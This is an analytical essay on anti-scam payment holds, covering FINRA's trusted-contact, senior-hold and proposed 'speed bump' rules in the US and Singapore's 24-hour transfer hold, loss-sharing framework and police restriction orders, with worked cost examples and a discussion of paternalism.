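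### Arranging help in advance

Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when an individual of any age opens an account. The firm can call this person if it can't reach the customer, is concerned about the customer's health or memory, or suspects exploitation.

Calling a contact the customer has named is the easiest intervention to justify, because customers choose the contact while nothing is wrong. A customer who names her sister has consented to the phone call, although not to a hold. The firm can also reach someone who isn't under the scammer's influence. In two of the three British cases that UK Finance described, the customer changed their mind after relatives became involved.

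In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't remember anyone asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. Firms could therefore raise the figure a good deal by asking. According to NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, FINRA's inspections found that some firms left the trusted contact question out of the letter they send customers every three years to update their records.

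FINRA's proposal would let firms say "emergency contact" instead, and let a customer name one person for all their accounts, including future ones. SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokerage firms, thinks customers will understand the new term more easily. NASAA worries that customers will misunderstand it. A customer might name the neighbour who has her spare key, expecting him to get a call if she has a fall, and then find that her broker has been discussing her savings with him. NASAA wants firms to explain in writing when they might call the contact, and to check at least once a year that the customer still wants the same person.

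### Whether such laws reduce abuse

State laws give brokers similar powers. In 2016 NASAA adopted a Model Act for states to copy. It requires brokers and investment advisers to report suspected exploitation to state agencies, lets them delay withdrawals, and protects them from liability if they act in good faith and with reasonable care. Most states now require reports and permit delays, according to PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors.

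The economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared states that adopted these laws at different dates. If cases fall in a state just after it adopts the law but stay level in states that haven't yet adopted it, the law is a likely cause, because a national change such as a new kind of scam would have affected all of them. They measured cases using reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial firms send to the US Treasury, and crime data from the FBI. The estimated reduction in cases is 4–6% in one draft of the study and 6–9% in another.

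Fewer reports could mean less abuse or just less reporting. A firm that now has to write to a state agency might not bother to tell the Treasury as well. But a law that requires staff to be trained to look for exploitation and to report it should increase reports, so a fall is stronger evidence of less abuse than it first appears. The FBI data help because they come from police forces and don't depend on brokers filing reports, although they miss victims who never go to the police.

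Even by the higher estimate, the laws prevented fewer than one in ten cases. The estimate also can't isolate the effect of holds, because the Model Act introduced reporting, legal protection and delays together. A law could reduce abuse without any firm holding a payment, for example if a relative stealing from his mother feared being reported. Neither outcome includes the genuine withdrawals that firms delayed.

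### The 2026 proposals

FINRA wants to add three extensions of 30 business days each to Rule 2165, which would raise the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145, or 29 weeks. Firms had told FINRA that protective services often hadn't finished investigating when the 55 days ran out, and sometimes hadn't answered requests for an update. To use each extension, a firm would have to follow up with the authority, get no answer and still believe that someone is exploiting the customer. An automatic acknowledgement wouldn't count as an answer.

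The evidence for 145 days is thin. FINRA relies partly on a survey of its member firms from 2020, when the limit was 25 business days. About 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a matter in that time. For matters that ran over, 35% of respondents reported an average of 26 to 50 business days and 59% reported 51 to 100, so at most 6% had an average above 100. Individual cases can take longer than the average, and the national association of adult protective services says some investigations stay open for more than a year. But a 145-day hold would also be too short for those cases, and the survey supports a limit nearer 100 days than 145.

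Proposed Rule 2166 would let a firm delay a withdrawal or a trade by any adult customer if it reasonably believes that a third party is deceiving them. FINRA calls this a "speed bump" and says the aim is to reach the customer away from the scammer, explain the suspected fraud and persuade them not to go ahead. The argument for covering all adults is that people under 60 made 64% of the fraud reports that the Federal Trade Commission received in 2024. A long hold would not allow time for an investigation when the victim is a healthy 45-year-old, because there is no equivalent of adult protective services to carry one out.

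The definition of fraud requires deception, so the new rule wouldn't protect a 45-year-old whose partner threatens her. Rule 2165 wouldn't either, unless she also had an impairment.

FINRA cites two studies to support the benefit of a pause. In an experiment by Katharina Kircanski and colleagues, strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, made people more willing to buy falsely advertised goods. In a survey of 1,375 people who had reported scams, those who already knew about a type of scam were less likely to lose money to it. Both findings are consistent with the idea of a cooling-off period, but neither study tested one. They apply better to an investor whom a caller has just frightened than to one who has been messaging a fake fund manager for two months and is calm.

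In January 2026 FINRA proposed a maximum hold of five business days. It had considered ten, which would give firms more time to investigate and perhaps meet the customer, but decided against it because of the cost to the customer's investments and concerns about autonomy. The version it filed with the SEC on 13 August allows ten (FINRA, 2026). According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), firms and advocacy groups had both asked for more time, and in the filing FINRA repeats the argument about investigating and meeting customers that it had found insufficient in January.

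Some firms already have contract terms that let them hold money for longer than either limit, and the new rule wouldn't stop them from using those terms. Ten days is the longest hold for which a firm could claim the rule's protection.

The SEC had not ruled on the proposal by 1 December 2026, according to its running list of notices and orders, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publication to approve or reject a filing. FINRA's newsletter *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* gave 30 September as the deadline for comments. If the SEC allowed the usual 21 days for comments, the 240 days will end in early May 2027. Until it approves the change, the limit on holds stays at 55 business days and brokers have no speed bump for other customers, except under their contracts or state law.

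### What the comment letters dispute

The widest disagreement is over whether firms should have to act. PIABA argues that brokers already have a duty to protect clients from outside fraudsters when they see warning signs, and wants FINRA to state that the duty includes delaying a withdrawal. SIFMA welcomes the rule because it is optional, and wants the text to say that firms may ignore it and rely on their contracts. Both positions match their members' interests, since PIABA's members would bring the lawsuits that SIFMA's members would have to defend.

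PIABA explains the incentives better. The Cardozo Clinic, a New York law school's free legal service for lower-income investors, says that firms often treat scam payments as the customer's responsibility because the customer authorised them, and quotes one broker's guarantee that excludes scams from reimbursement. A firm that doesn't share the loss has little to gain from using an optional power to prevent it. FINRA concedes that a firm that doesn't use the speed bump may face complaints and legal action, but says that risk exists with or without the rule. A duty to use the speed bump, though, could lead brokers, like banks, to hold too many genuine transactions.

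In two of the clinic's cases, a call could have helped the customer. A 78-year-old woman in Brooklyn met a fraudster on WhatsApp who spoke her native language and persuaded her to use a fake trading site. She first sent savings from elsewhere, then months later withdrew money from her brokerage account while her broker was on holiday. She lost more than $155,000, including money she had set aside for a daughter with disabilities. Another retiree, locked out of his account, rang a fake support number that appeared at the top of his search results. He let the person who answered control his device and made two transfers of $5,000. He became suspicious within minutes but couldn't reach a person at his real broker.

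A hold would almost certainly have saved the second customer, who had already worked out that something was wrong. It is less clear that a hold would have saved the first, who had trusted the man for months. The clinic believes a conversation would probably have been enough, but the British cases give less reason for hope.

Several letters ask what a firm needs for a "reasonable belief". NASAA fears that without examples some firms will treat any large or unusual transaction as suspicious, so it asks FINRA to list the kinds of facts that would be sufficient. It also urges caution over FINRA's plan to let specialists in fraud or in protecting older investors place holds, and says they would need significant training. It suggests instead that those specialists investigate and a smaller group of supervisory, compliance or legal staff decide whether to place a hold, which would lower the risk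 that a firm applies inconsistent standards.

The Cardozo Clinic wants FINRA to confirm that an alert from AI or other software can support a reasonable belief, even if nobody has spoken to the customer. Online-only brokers may have no other starting point. An alert alone seems enough to start a hold of a day or so. But the clinic suggests that a first transfer to a newly linked account could by itself create a presumption that a delay is justified. Every customer who changes banks makes such a transfer, so most of the customers affected would be making legitimate transfers. The presumption would be a much better reason for a phone call than for a ten-day hold. FINRA is separately preparing guidance on how its rules apply to firms' use of AI tools, which may settle how much weight firms can give an alert.

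SIFMA and FINRA differ over who should be told about a speed bump. The January version would have required firms to notify all authorised parties and a trusted contact within two business days. SIFMA wants this to be optional, because the customer can often clear up the matter alone, and people may stop naming contacts if their broker keeps calling those contacts. The objection is fair when a 35-year-old answers the phone and resolves the doubt in ten minutes, but it is weaker when the customer can't be reached or insists on paying, because the contact's opinion is most useful then. FINRA could require firms to call the contact only if they still have doubts after two days.

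SIFMA also wants longer limits. In its letter, it says customers sometimes take more than five business days to answer a question about fraud, then calls 60 days the most appropriate period because some electronic transfers can be recalled for that long after they go through. Slow replies support a limit of ten days, but the recall period has little to do with how long it takes to talk to a customer.

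SIFMA's request on complaints deserves more resistance. It asks FINRA to exempt complaints about fraud holds from the reports that firms must file, or at least to keep them off individual brokers' records. Keeping brokers' records clear is sensible, because brokers don't decide on holds and might well hesitate to raise a concern if a complaint could stay on their record when they change jobs. But complaints are among the few signs of how often firms hold genuine transactions, so if firms didn't have to report them at all, FINRA would find it harder to learn whether its new rule was working. Guidance on complaint reporting is on FINRA's agenda for late 2026.

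NASAA, which supports the speed bump, is the most sceptical of the regulators about 145 days. It recalls hearing, while drafting the Model Act, that long holds had left customers with unpaid bills and bounced cheques, and that some older people had split or stopped their medication while they waited for their money. FINRA's proposal partly addresses this, because a firm that restricts a whole account loses the rule's protection unless it lets through legitimate payments such as regular bills. But a customer with an irregular expense, such as a new boiler, would still have to persuade the firm.

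Others object on behalf of customers who have done nothing unusual. In *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02*, Yon (2026), an individual investor, supports fraud protection but fears "unjustified interference" in its name. The American Securities Association, another industry body, backs short delays but warns against "months-long freezes". FINRA accepts that some investors will see holds as an imposition that outweighs the protection, and that delays can cost them money, though it says it can't estimate how much.

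### An investor who wants to sell in a falling market

Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares in a falling market. She orders her broker to sell them all and send the proceeds to an account she has never used before. She may be frightened and moving her money to a savings bank, or a fake adviser may have told her to move it to a "safe" platform.

A falling market makes fraud harder to tell apart from genuine selling. The Cardozo Clinic lists the rapid sale of long-held investments as a warning sign, but thousands of genuine customers do the same in a bad week. Unless the firm adjusts its model, a risk score that meant a one-in-ten chance of fraud in a calm month might mean a one-in-fifty chance that week.

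The proposed speed bump would allow a delay of ten business days if she is 64 and in good health, but at 65 she could face a delay of 145 business days, or 29 weeks. Suppose her shares fall 8% in the first ten business days and 20% over the 29 weeks. Suppose also that, if she is a scam victim, a short hold has a 40% chance of saving her and a long hold a 60% chance. The table uses the same reasoning as the earlier threshold formula, but it counts only the shares' value at the end of the hold as saved. The costs of holding cash are guesses.

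| What the firm holds | Cost if she is genuine | What she keeps if it is a scam and the hold works | Chance the hold works | Hold only if the chance of a scam is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sale, 10 business days | $8,000 | $92,000 | 0.4 | 18% |
| The sale, 145 business days | $20,000 | $80,000 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Only the withdrawal, 10 business days | $200 | $100,000 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Only the withdrawal, 145 business days | $2,000 | $100,000 | 0.6 | 3% |

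Which step the firm holds matters more than how long the hold lasts. Selling the shares doesn't give a scammer anything, because the money stays in the customer's account. The firm can sell at Monday's price, as she asked, and hold only the transfer to the new account. She may owe tax on the sale, and if the transfer turns out to be a scam, she may wish she had kept the shares. But she will have avoided the loss she was worried about.

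Prices might also recover during the hold and leave her better off, but the delay would still harm her by making her bear a risk she had decided to give up. American rules give her little protection against this. FINRA, quoting SEC staff, has reminded firms that neither federal securities law nor its own rules require them to accept an order when they think the legal risk is unacceptable. Mrs Philipp's bank, by contrast, had a strict duty to carry out a clear order unless its contract said otherwise.

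Sometimes the trade itself is the fraud, as when scammers run fake investment clubs that talk members into buying an obscure share, then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. A firm that suspects this has to hold the purchase, because holding a later withdrawal would be too late. It can still let the customer sell her existing shares and keep the cash.

By these figures, whether a long hold is worth extending also depends on what the firm delayed. If it delayed the sale, extending the hold from 10 to 145 business days would raise the expected saving for a victim by $11,200 and the cost to a genuine seller by $12,000, so the extension would be worthwhile only if the firm thought a scam more likely than not. If it delayed only the withdrawal, the extension would be worthwhile if the chance of a scam were above about 8%. These numbers depend on a guess that the extra time adds 20 percentage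 points to the chance of success, an effect nobody has measured.

A short hold for everyone is easier to defend than a long hold for some, because it stays within soft paternalism and treats a 64-year-old investor the same as a 65-year-old. But it will sometimes be too short. A ten-business-day hold on Mrs Philipp's first payment would have ended three days before she accepted that it was a scam.

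The best reason for a longer hold is that an investigator needs time to see a customer who can't speak freely or no longer understands what is happening to her money. Either can happen at any age, and Rule 2165 already covers impaired adults under 65. If a competent 66-year-old has heard the firm's explanation and still wants to sell, the extra months would override her choice. SIFMA has asked FINRA how a firm could convert a speed bump into a Rule 2165 hold. If the Rule 2165 period started from zero after the speed bump, the firm could hold her money for as many as 155 business days.

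Under the proposed extensions, the firm could also go on holding her money after day 55 because an agency had failed to reply, so she would wait longer if the agency neglected her case. It would be fairer to require the agency, or a court, to ask for each extension. Some scams would then succeed because an overworked office didn't answer in time, but a customer wouldn't lose the use of her savings for half a year based only on one firm's belief.

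## Singapore: an automatic 24-hour hold and police orders

Since October 2025, Singapore's largest banks have held certain transfers simply because too much money was leaving an account too quickly. American brokers, by contrast, need some reason to suspect fraud before they hold a customer's money. If a customer keeps paying a scammer despite warnings, Singapore's police can also order banks to stop nearly all of their transactions for up to six months.

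Most scam victims in Singapore send the money themselves, in what the police call "self-effected transfers". These made up 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Victims of all scams lost S$410.6 million in the same period, 17.9% less than a year earlier. Self-effected transfers probably account for a larger share of losses than of reports, since they made up 86% of reports and 94% of losses in the first nine months of 2024, according to Sun Xueling's *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2025), a home affairs minister's speech presenting the bill to Parliament.

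Half of the cases in early 2026 cost S$1,350 or less, but 4.7%, roughly 790 cases, cost at least S$100,000 each. The banks introduced the 24-hour hold to prevent large losses like these.

### More than half the account within a day

The hold began on 15 October 2025 at DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC, Maybank and Standard Chartered. The banks' trade body, the Association of Banks in Singapore, describes it in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The hold covers personal accounts with a balance of at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total leaving the account over 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank also stops the digital transfers that follow.

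Suppose a customer with S$80,000 in her account sends S$30,000 at ten on Tuesday morning. That is 37.5% of the balance, so it goes straight through. At two in the afternoon she sends another S$15,000, which brings the total to S$45,000, or 56% of the original balance. Her bank holds the second transfer until two on Wednesday afternoon. If she then tries to send S$50 to a friend, the bank holds that too. If both large transfers were going to a scammer, the hold gives her a chance to save the S$15,000, but the first S$30,000 is already gone.

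The app tells the customer about the hold immediately. She can cancel the transfer during the 24 hours, and if she does nothing, the bank sends it. Under the British and American rules, a bank or broker that holds a payment has to investigate it, but a Singaporean bank can wait out the hold without investigating. If the bank rejects the transfer instead of holding it, she has to verify it with the bank and order it again.

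Regular standing orders, direct debits (known locally as GIRO payments) and bills paid to organisations the bank recognises are exempt, so a household's electricity bill should still go through. Cash withdrawals are also unaffected.

Customers who can't wait can verify the transfer at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* page tells them to use one of its cash machines with their card and PIN. A thief who has stolen only the log-in details will fail this check, but a customer being coached by a scammer can still pass it with her own card and PIN.

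A coached customer therefore has to change her own mind. *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), a news report republished by the Singaporean university NTU, quotes Raymond See of DBS's anti-scam team as saying that "quite a number of customers" call within the 24 hours to cancel, including some who had argued with staff. He gives no figure, and those customers had spoken to his team, so his account is weak evidence about people who receive only a notice in an app.

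The association advises customers to plan urgent payments, such as share purchases, in advance to avoid fees and charges from a delay. Customers keep earning interest on the held money but bear these charges themselves, whereas a British bank using its four-day power would have to cover them.

### People moving money to themselves

Customers can't opt out of the hold or approve a recipient in advance. Many complaints come from people moving savings to their own accounts at other banks. Rain Tan, a civil servant, told reporters that it was now almost impossible to switch banks easily when a fixed deposit matured. His transfer limit is S$200,000 a day, so moving S$500,000 was already slow, and the hold adds to the wait.

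A reader's letter to the Straits Times asked banks to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts from the hold. In *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) refused on behalf of the banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, for two reasons. A bank can't confirm who owns an account at another bank, and scammers sometimes have victims move money between their own accounts before taking it.

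Name checks like Britain's could largely solve the first problem, though a match on a common name wouldn't prove that both accounts belong to the same person. The second reason is stronger, because the first bank can't protect the money once it reaches an account with weaker controls.

Other customers have asked for more control over anti-scam checks like these. Singapore Law Watch quotes a business owner who had to make a S$300,000 transfer twice because of one such measure. He wanted to be able to opt out by promising not to hold the bank responsible for losses. Alvin Chow, who runs a financial education company, planned to keep his transfers below the threshold and spread them over several days.

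The authorities have published little about how the hold is working. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (February 2026) acknowledged that the policy had inconvenienced some customers with genuine payments, and said that a "substantial number" of the transactions banks flag for fraud prove legitimate. It didn't give the number of transfers held, cancelled or released early. The association's claim that security measures prevented S$78 million in losses covers January to July 2025, before the hold began.

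Scam losses have fallen since then, which is consistent with the hold working. Cases costing S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5% in the first half of 2026, and total losses fell by 17.9%. Excluding losses from fake business emails, which mostly target companies and so largely fall outside the hold, total losses fell by about 26%. Those email losses almost tripled to S$57.3 million. But the number of cases had already started falling in early 2025, and the police mainly credit other work, such as blocking scammers' phone lines and websites and ordering Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Nobody has separated the effect of the hold from these other factors.

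Kelvin Law, an accounting academic at Nanyang Technological University, has suggested that banks publish quarterly figures on their false-positive rates, the average time they take to release urgent genuine payments, and the losses they prevent. He also wants an independent body to provide redress for wrongful delays. Publishing the figures would cost banks little because they must already record when they hold and release each transfer.

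### A fixed trigger compared with a risk score

Unlike a risk score, a fixed trigger is predictable. A customer who knows the rule can work out whether a bank will hold her transfer and check afterwards whether the bank applied the rule correctly. The bank also doesn't have to judge whether she seems confused, too old to manage her money or likely to fall for a romance scam. A 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same balance are treated the same.

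The price is that the trigger ignores most of what a bank knows. The table applies it to some invented customers.

| Customer | Balance | Sent within 24 hours | Share of balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver making two transfers | S$80,000 | S$30,000, then S$15,000 | 56% | Bank stops the second |
| Same saver, smaller second transfer | S$80,000 | S$30,000, then S$10,000 | 50% | Both go through |
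| Camper van buyer paying a seller already reported for fraud | S$60,000 | S$20,000 | 33% | Goes through |
| Saver moving money to her own account elsewhere | S$210,000 | S$200,000 | 95% | Bank stops it |
| Retiree sending everything to a fake police officer | S$49,000 | S$49,000 | 100% | Goes through |

The camper van buyer would do badly under this rule if the seller were a fraudster. But if the seller were genuine and the buyer had S$35,000 more to move that day, the buyer could release the held payment at a cash machine before six o'clock, which is much better than waiting for a bank investigator to call.

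Banks run other fraud checks alongside the trigger, so a risk score might still lead them to stop the payment to the reported seller or the retiree's transfer. The trigger gives large accounts a minimum level of protection when those checks find nothing. The association says in its *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) that a threshold below S$50,000 could cause too many false alerts.

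A scammer who knows the rule can also avoid triggering it. In the second row of the table, exactly half of the money leaves without a hold. A day later the remaining S$40,000 is below the rule's minimum balance, so the scammer could have the customer send all of it. A scammer could empty an account of S$800,000 this way in six daily transfers, if the customer's transfer limit allowed it and the bank's other checks missed it. Scammers can also get around the rule by using cash, and police say people posing as officials still persuade victims to deposit it at machines or hand it over in person.

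The trigger covers only accounts holding at least S$50,000, so more than S$25,000 must leave within a day to set it off. In early 2026, 78% of scam cases involved losses of less than S$10,000, so those payments could not set it off by themselves. Some very large losses would not set it off either. Kenneth Lee, a 29-year-old marketing professional, sent about S$165,000 to a fake investment scheme over two months, in transfers that began at S$500 and rose to as much as S$20,000. No single transfer was big enough to set off the trigger. He said he would have been "super grateful" if his bank had called him or paused any of them.

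The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how accurate the trigger has to be. Suppose a hold costs a genuine customer S$20 and has a 40% chance of saving a victim S$30,000. The hold is then worthwhile if more than about one in 600 of the stopped transfers is a scam. If the customer only gets a notice in an app, and the hold works just 10% of the time because nobody speaks to them, more than about one in 150 must be a scam. Both rates seem achievable for transfers of this size, but without published results this is a guess.

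### When a bank has to pay for a missed hold

The hold grew out of the Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines that can make banks and telecoms companies pay for certain phishing losses. The government promised the framework in 2022, after nearly 800 OCBC customers lost S$13.7 million to scammers. The framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024).

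The framework covers scams in which someone impersonates a real organisation, sends the customer a link to a fake website and uses the log-in details typed there to make payments. The guidelines call these payments "seemingly authorised" transactions, although the customer never ordered them.

Banks have five duties. The first is to make customers wait 12 hours before they can carry out high-risk activities, such as adding a payee, from a newly registered device. The second and third are to send real-time alerts about those activities and about outgoing payments. The fourth is to run a 24-hour reporting line with a "kill switch" that lets customers suspend their own accounts. The fifth is to watch for accounts that someone is rapidly emptying and block or hold the transfers. This last duty began on 16 June 2025, according to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. Since October the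 seven large banks have applied the same trigger to all digital transfers, including those that customers order themselves. Telecoms companies must filter text messages for known scam links and block unauthorised senders.

Responsibility for the loss then follows a set order that officials call a "waterfall". A bank that failed in any duty pays the customer's whole loss, the minister Alvin Tan explained in a reply published in Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023). If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the full loss, The Straits Times reported when the authorities adopted the framework.

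Suppose a thief steals the log-in details of the customer with S$80,000 and sends S$45,000 in one transfer. If her bank neither blocks nor holds it, the bank owes her S$45,000. If the thief sends exactly S$40,000, the bank has no duty to hold it, and she could lose all of it. Customers have no right to a goodwill payment. Banks may still make one, and MAS has pressed them to be more generous, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Coverage of Shared Responsibility Framework Against Phishing Scams* (2023).

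The framework excludes investment and romance scams because the victim authorises the payment, as Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) reported when the authorities first proposed it. Most of the framework's duties are designed to keep strangers out of the account, and those controls have not failed when a deceived customer logs in and pays. MAS also argues that even sophisticated systems struggle to tell a payment induced by deception from a genuine one.

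That second argument is weaker than it looks. To apply the 24-hour trigger, a bank only has to add up the day's transfers, not recognise deception, so it would be easy to establish whether it had failed to hold a payment that the victim ordered. The authorities could make the bank liable for that failure without adopting a rule as broad as the British refund rule. It would be harder to decide what to do about a customer who got the hold lifted at a cash machine because the scammer told her to.

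More than four in five reported scams involve transfers that victims make themselves, so the framework can cover fewer than a fifth of cases. It also gives customers nothing for a needless delay, which helps explain why banks are reluctant to widen the exemptions.

### Money Lock

Customers who want more protection than the hold gives can use Money Lock to set aside part of their savings so that nobody can transfer it digitally. A customer with S$200,000 might lock S$170,000 and keep S$30,000 for everyday use. Neither she nor a thief with her password could then transfer more than S$30,000 digitally until she unlocked the rest.

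Letting a customer lock her own money is the easiest restriction in Singapore to reconcile with her freedom, because she chooses it in advance, as she would a trusted contact. The lock also protects her against small daily transfers, which the 24-hour trigger doesn't. A scammer can still persuade her to unlock the money, but that adds a step at which she or someone at the bank might notice the problem. However, people who are sure they would never fall for a scam see little reason to use the lock, and many scam victims are people like this.

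Customers can therefore tighten the controls on their own money in advance but can't loosen them. An opt-out from the hold would be riskier than Money Lock, because a scammer could tell a victim to use it. A waiting period of a month or so before the opt-out took effect would deal with most of that risk, but it would not protect someone whose trust a scammer had been building for longer.

### Police orders for people who won't believe the warning

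A day's delay won't help someone who has trusted a scammer for years. Sun told Parliament about a 64-year-old woman who sent money to a man she had met online. He said he was working on an offshore oil rig and would marry her when the project ended. The police and her family tried to convince her that he was a fraud, but she kept paying for about two years and lost around S$400,000 before she believed them. At the time, neither the police nor the banks had the legal power to stop her.

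The Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, gives the police that power. An officer can issue a "restriction order" if they have reason to believe that a person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow money for a scammer's benefit. The officer must also decide that the order is necessary to protect the person. In practice, the director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, has to approve each order, according to Sun's closing speech on the bill (2025).

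She said officers consider whether the person is still in touch with the scammer, has already sent money, still believes the story and is likely to pay again. The police are meant to try everything else first. For example, if a victim agrees to let a trusted brother or sister watch their transactions through a joint account, the police may decide an order isn't necessary.

The police normally send an order to all seven large banks at once, and to a smaller bank if they suspect that the person will use an account there. The order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit, so it is far broader than a hold on one payment. A bank that disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$3,000. Banks can't be sued for complying in good faith and with reasonable care.

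The first order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times, by up to 30 days each, so the limit is 180 days. They can lift it sooner if the danger passes. While an order is in force, they may bring in relatives, a counsellor or a social worker.

People under an order can ask the police for a fixed sum for living expenses. To get more, they need evidence such as a rent demand or a medical bill. They can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. Useful evidence for an appeal would include proof that the suspected scammer is legitimate or that the person has willingly accepted other safeguards.

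The Act has gaps, some of them deliberate. It doesn't cover money held with cryptocurrency exchanges, e-wallets or remittance firms, though Sun said the government might add them later. A victim's order doesn't cover a friend who forwards money for her, so the police would have to consider a separate order for the friend. The offences the Act lists concern cheating, money laundering and computer misuse, so an order probably can't protect a woman whose partner threatens her until she pays him. Sun said that if the victim knows the suspected cheat in person, the police will act only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence" of an offence.

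### The first twelve orders

The police had issued six orders by September 2025 and 12 by 15 February 2026. Sun had expected five to ten a month, which would have produced about 37 to 75 by then. The shortfall could mean that officers persuade most victims without an order, or that they use the power very cautiously. It is unclear which, because when Sun spoke, the police weren't tracking how often officers succeeded in persuading victims.

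The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), an answer to Parliament, gives the status of the 12 orders as of February. The police had lifted one early because they judged that the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer. Two had lapsed after the full 180 days, and the other nine were still in force.

The two counts together show that at least five of the first six orders lasted more than four months. The two orders that lapsed must have been among those six. Even if the order that the police lifted was too, the other three were still in force in February, at least four and a half months after they began. A one-day delay evidently would not have been enough for the people under these orders.

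The answer doesn't cover whether the two people whose orders lapsed went back to paying the scammer. That outcome matters most for judging the law, and the police could find out by asking them. An order might still have helped if the scammer gave up before it lapsed.

Ten of the 12 asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved those requests. The other two did not ask. This is reassuring about food and rent, but people who have to ask a police officer for grocery money may still feel a loss of control, even if the police always approve.

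Kenneth Tiong, an MP, asked whether banks could instead impose graduated limits, such as a cap on transfers, or let regular bills go through. The ministry replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly, so it had decided not to prioritise this. The banks had raised the same difficulty in 2025 about direct debits and joint accounts. The ministry wanted to exempt joint accounts that need every holder's approval for a payment, because they would be harder for a scammer to empty, but the banks couldn't easily separate them, so it included them. An order can therefore block a husband from a joint account because of a scam against his wife, although the police have promised to help him access the money.

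Rebuilding seven banks' systems is hard to justify for only 12 orders, and officers can handle requests by hand. But a full freeze is harsher than necessary, because the police only need to keep money away from one scammer. The case for graduated limits will be much stronger if orders become common.

### The argument over a competent adult who disagrees

Restriction orders raise the problem of paternalism more sharply than any other measure in Singapore, because the person has already heard the warning, often several times, and rejected it. Dementia and confusion are not part of the officer's test, so an order can apply to a healthy 33-year-old, as in Sun's second example. The man sent S$200,000 to someone he had met on a dating site, dismissed warnings from the banks and the police, and then tried to borrow from his parents to invest more.

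According to Sun, around 90% of respondents to the public consultation supported the proposals, while a minority worried about intrusion and autonomy. Respondents chose to take part, and some had seen relatives lose money, so this isn't a reliable measure of public opinion. In Parliament, even supporters had doubts. Yip Hon Weng called the measures necessary but "highly intrusive", and said they remove "personal agency". Gerald Giam said the bill significantly changed the legal relationship between banks and their customers. Hazel Poa suggested letting people opt out, since they have the right to decide how to use their own money. Ng Ling Ling asked whether victims should ultimately bear the responsibility if the police can't convince them.

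Sun answered that the orders are temporary and a last resort. She said an individual who still pays after 180 days must take responsibility, because "we cannot handhold the victim indefinitely". She didn't directly explain why people shouldn't be able to opt out in advance. A scammer could tell a victim to opt out, but that concern wouldn't apply to a choice made years before the scam.

Sun also argued that scams harm more people than the victim. Relatives support victims afterwards, and some victims ask the government for financial help. This argument justifies the order by the harm to others, so it isn't paternalistic. But the same reasoning would apply to a man who puts his savings into a hopeless restaurant. Nobody proposes that the police should freeze his accounts, though he may also end up depending on his family and the state.

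A better defence is that the victim is mistaken about a fact. The woman with the oil-rig fiancé wanted to help a man who didn't exist. Police can often establish this with far more certainty than a bank working from a risk score, for instance by tracing the receiving accounts to other victims, and an order gives them time to show her the evidence. A month-long order is fairly easy to defend on these grounds. By the fifth extension, though, officers will usually have made every argument they have, and if nothing new has come to light, the order is close to hard paternalism.

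It would help if someone outside the police checked the later extensions. Appeals go to the Commissioner, who is senior to the officers who make the orders but runs the same force, and the Commissioner's decision is final. The police should be able to issue the first order alone, because the money may go within hours. By day 90, a judge or an independent panel could review the evidence without putting any money at risk.

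Olivine Lin, who teaches law, said in a news report on the new controls that a "somewhat paternalistic" approach might be the only feasible way to protect the most vulnerable. Mandy Tham, a finance professor, preferred to call the controls a cultural shift towards prevention. Samantha, whose 69-year-old father had sent a scammer more than S$120,000, wanted banks to intervene sooner and tell one another about known victims. She doubted that any law could stop someone as deep in denial as her father, and the orders that ran their full term give some support to that doubt.

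### The 2026 law and the account at the other end

On 9 September 2026, Parliament passed a law that lets the police act against the scammer's account as well as the victim's. The law takes effect on a date the minister chooses. David Sun's *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Straits Times, 2026) reports the vote.

Under an "account disabling order", the police can tell a bank, payment firm, cryptocurrency platform, telecoms company or online service to disable an account if they suspect that it has been or will be used for a scam. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it once by up to 30 more. Suspicion is a lower bar than the police's existing powers require. Goh Pei Ming's *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), the minister's opening speech, argues that the police need this lower bar to disable accounts before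 any victim pays.

In the case of the fake camper van, the police might disable the seller's account on the morning of the sale. The buyer's payment would fail, and he would keep his money without anybody questioning his judgment. Payments to other sellers would go through as usual. The scam offences these orders cover include extortion, so the police could close a blackmailer's account even though a restriction order might not protect the person paying.

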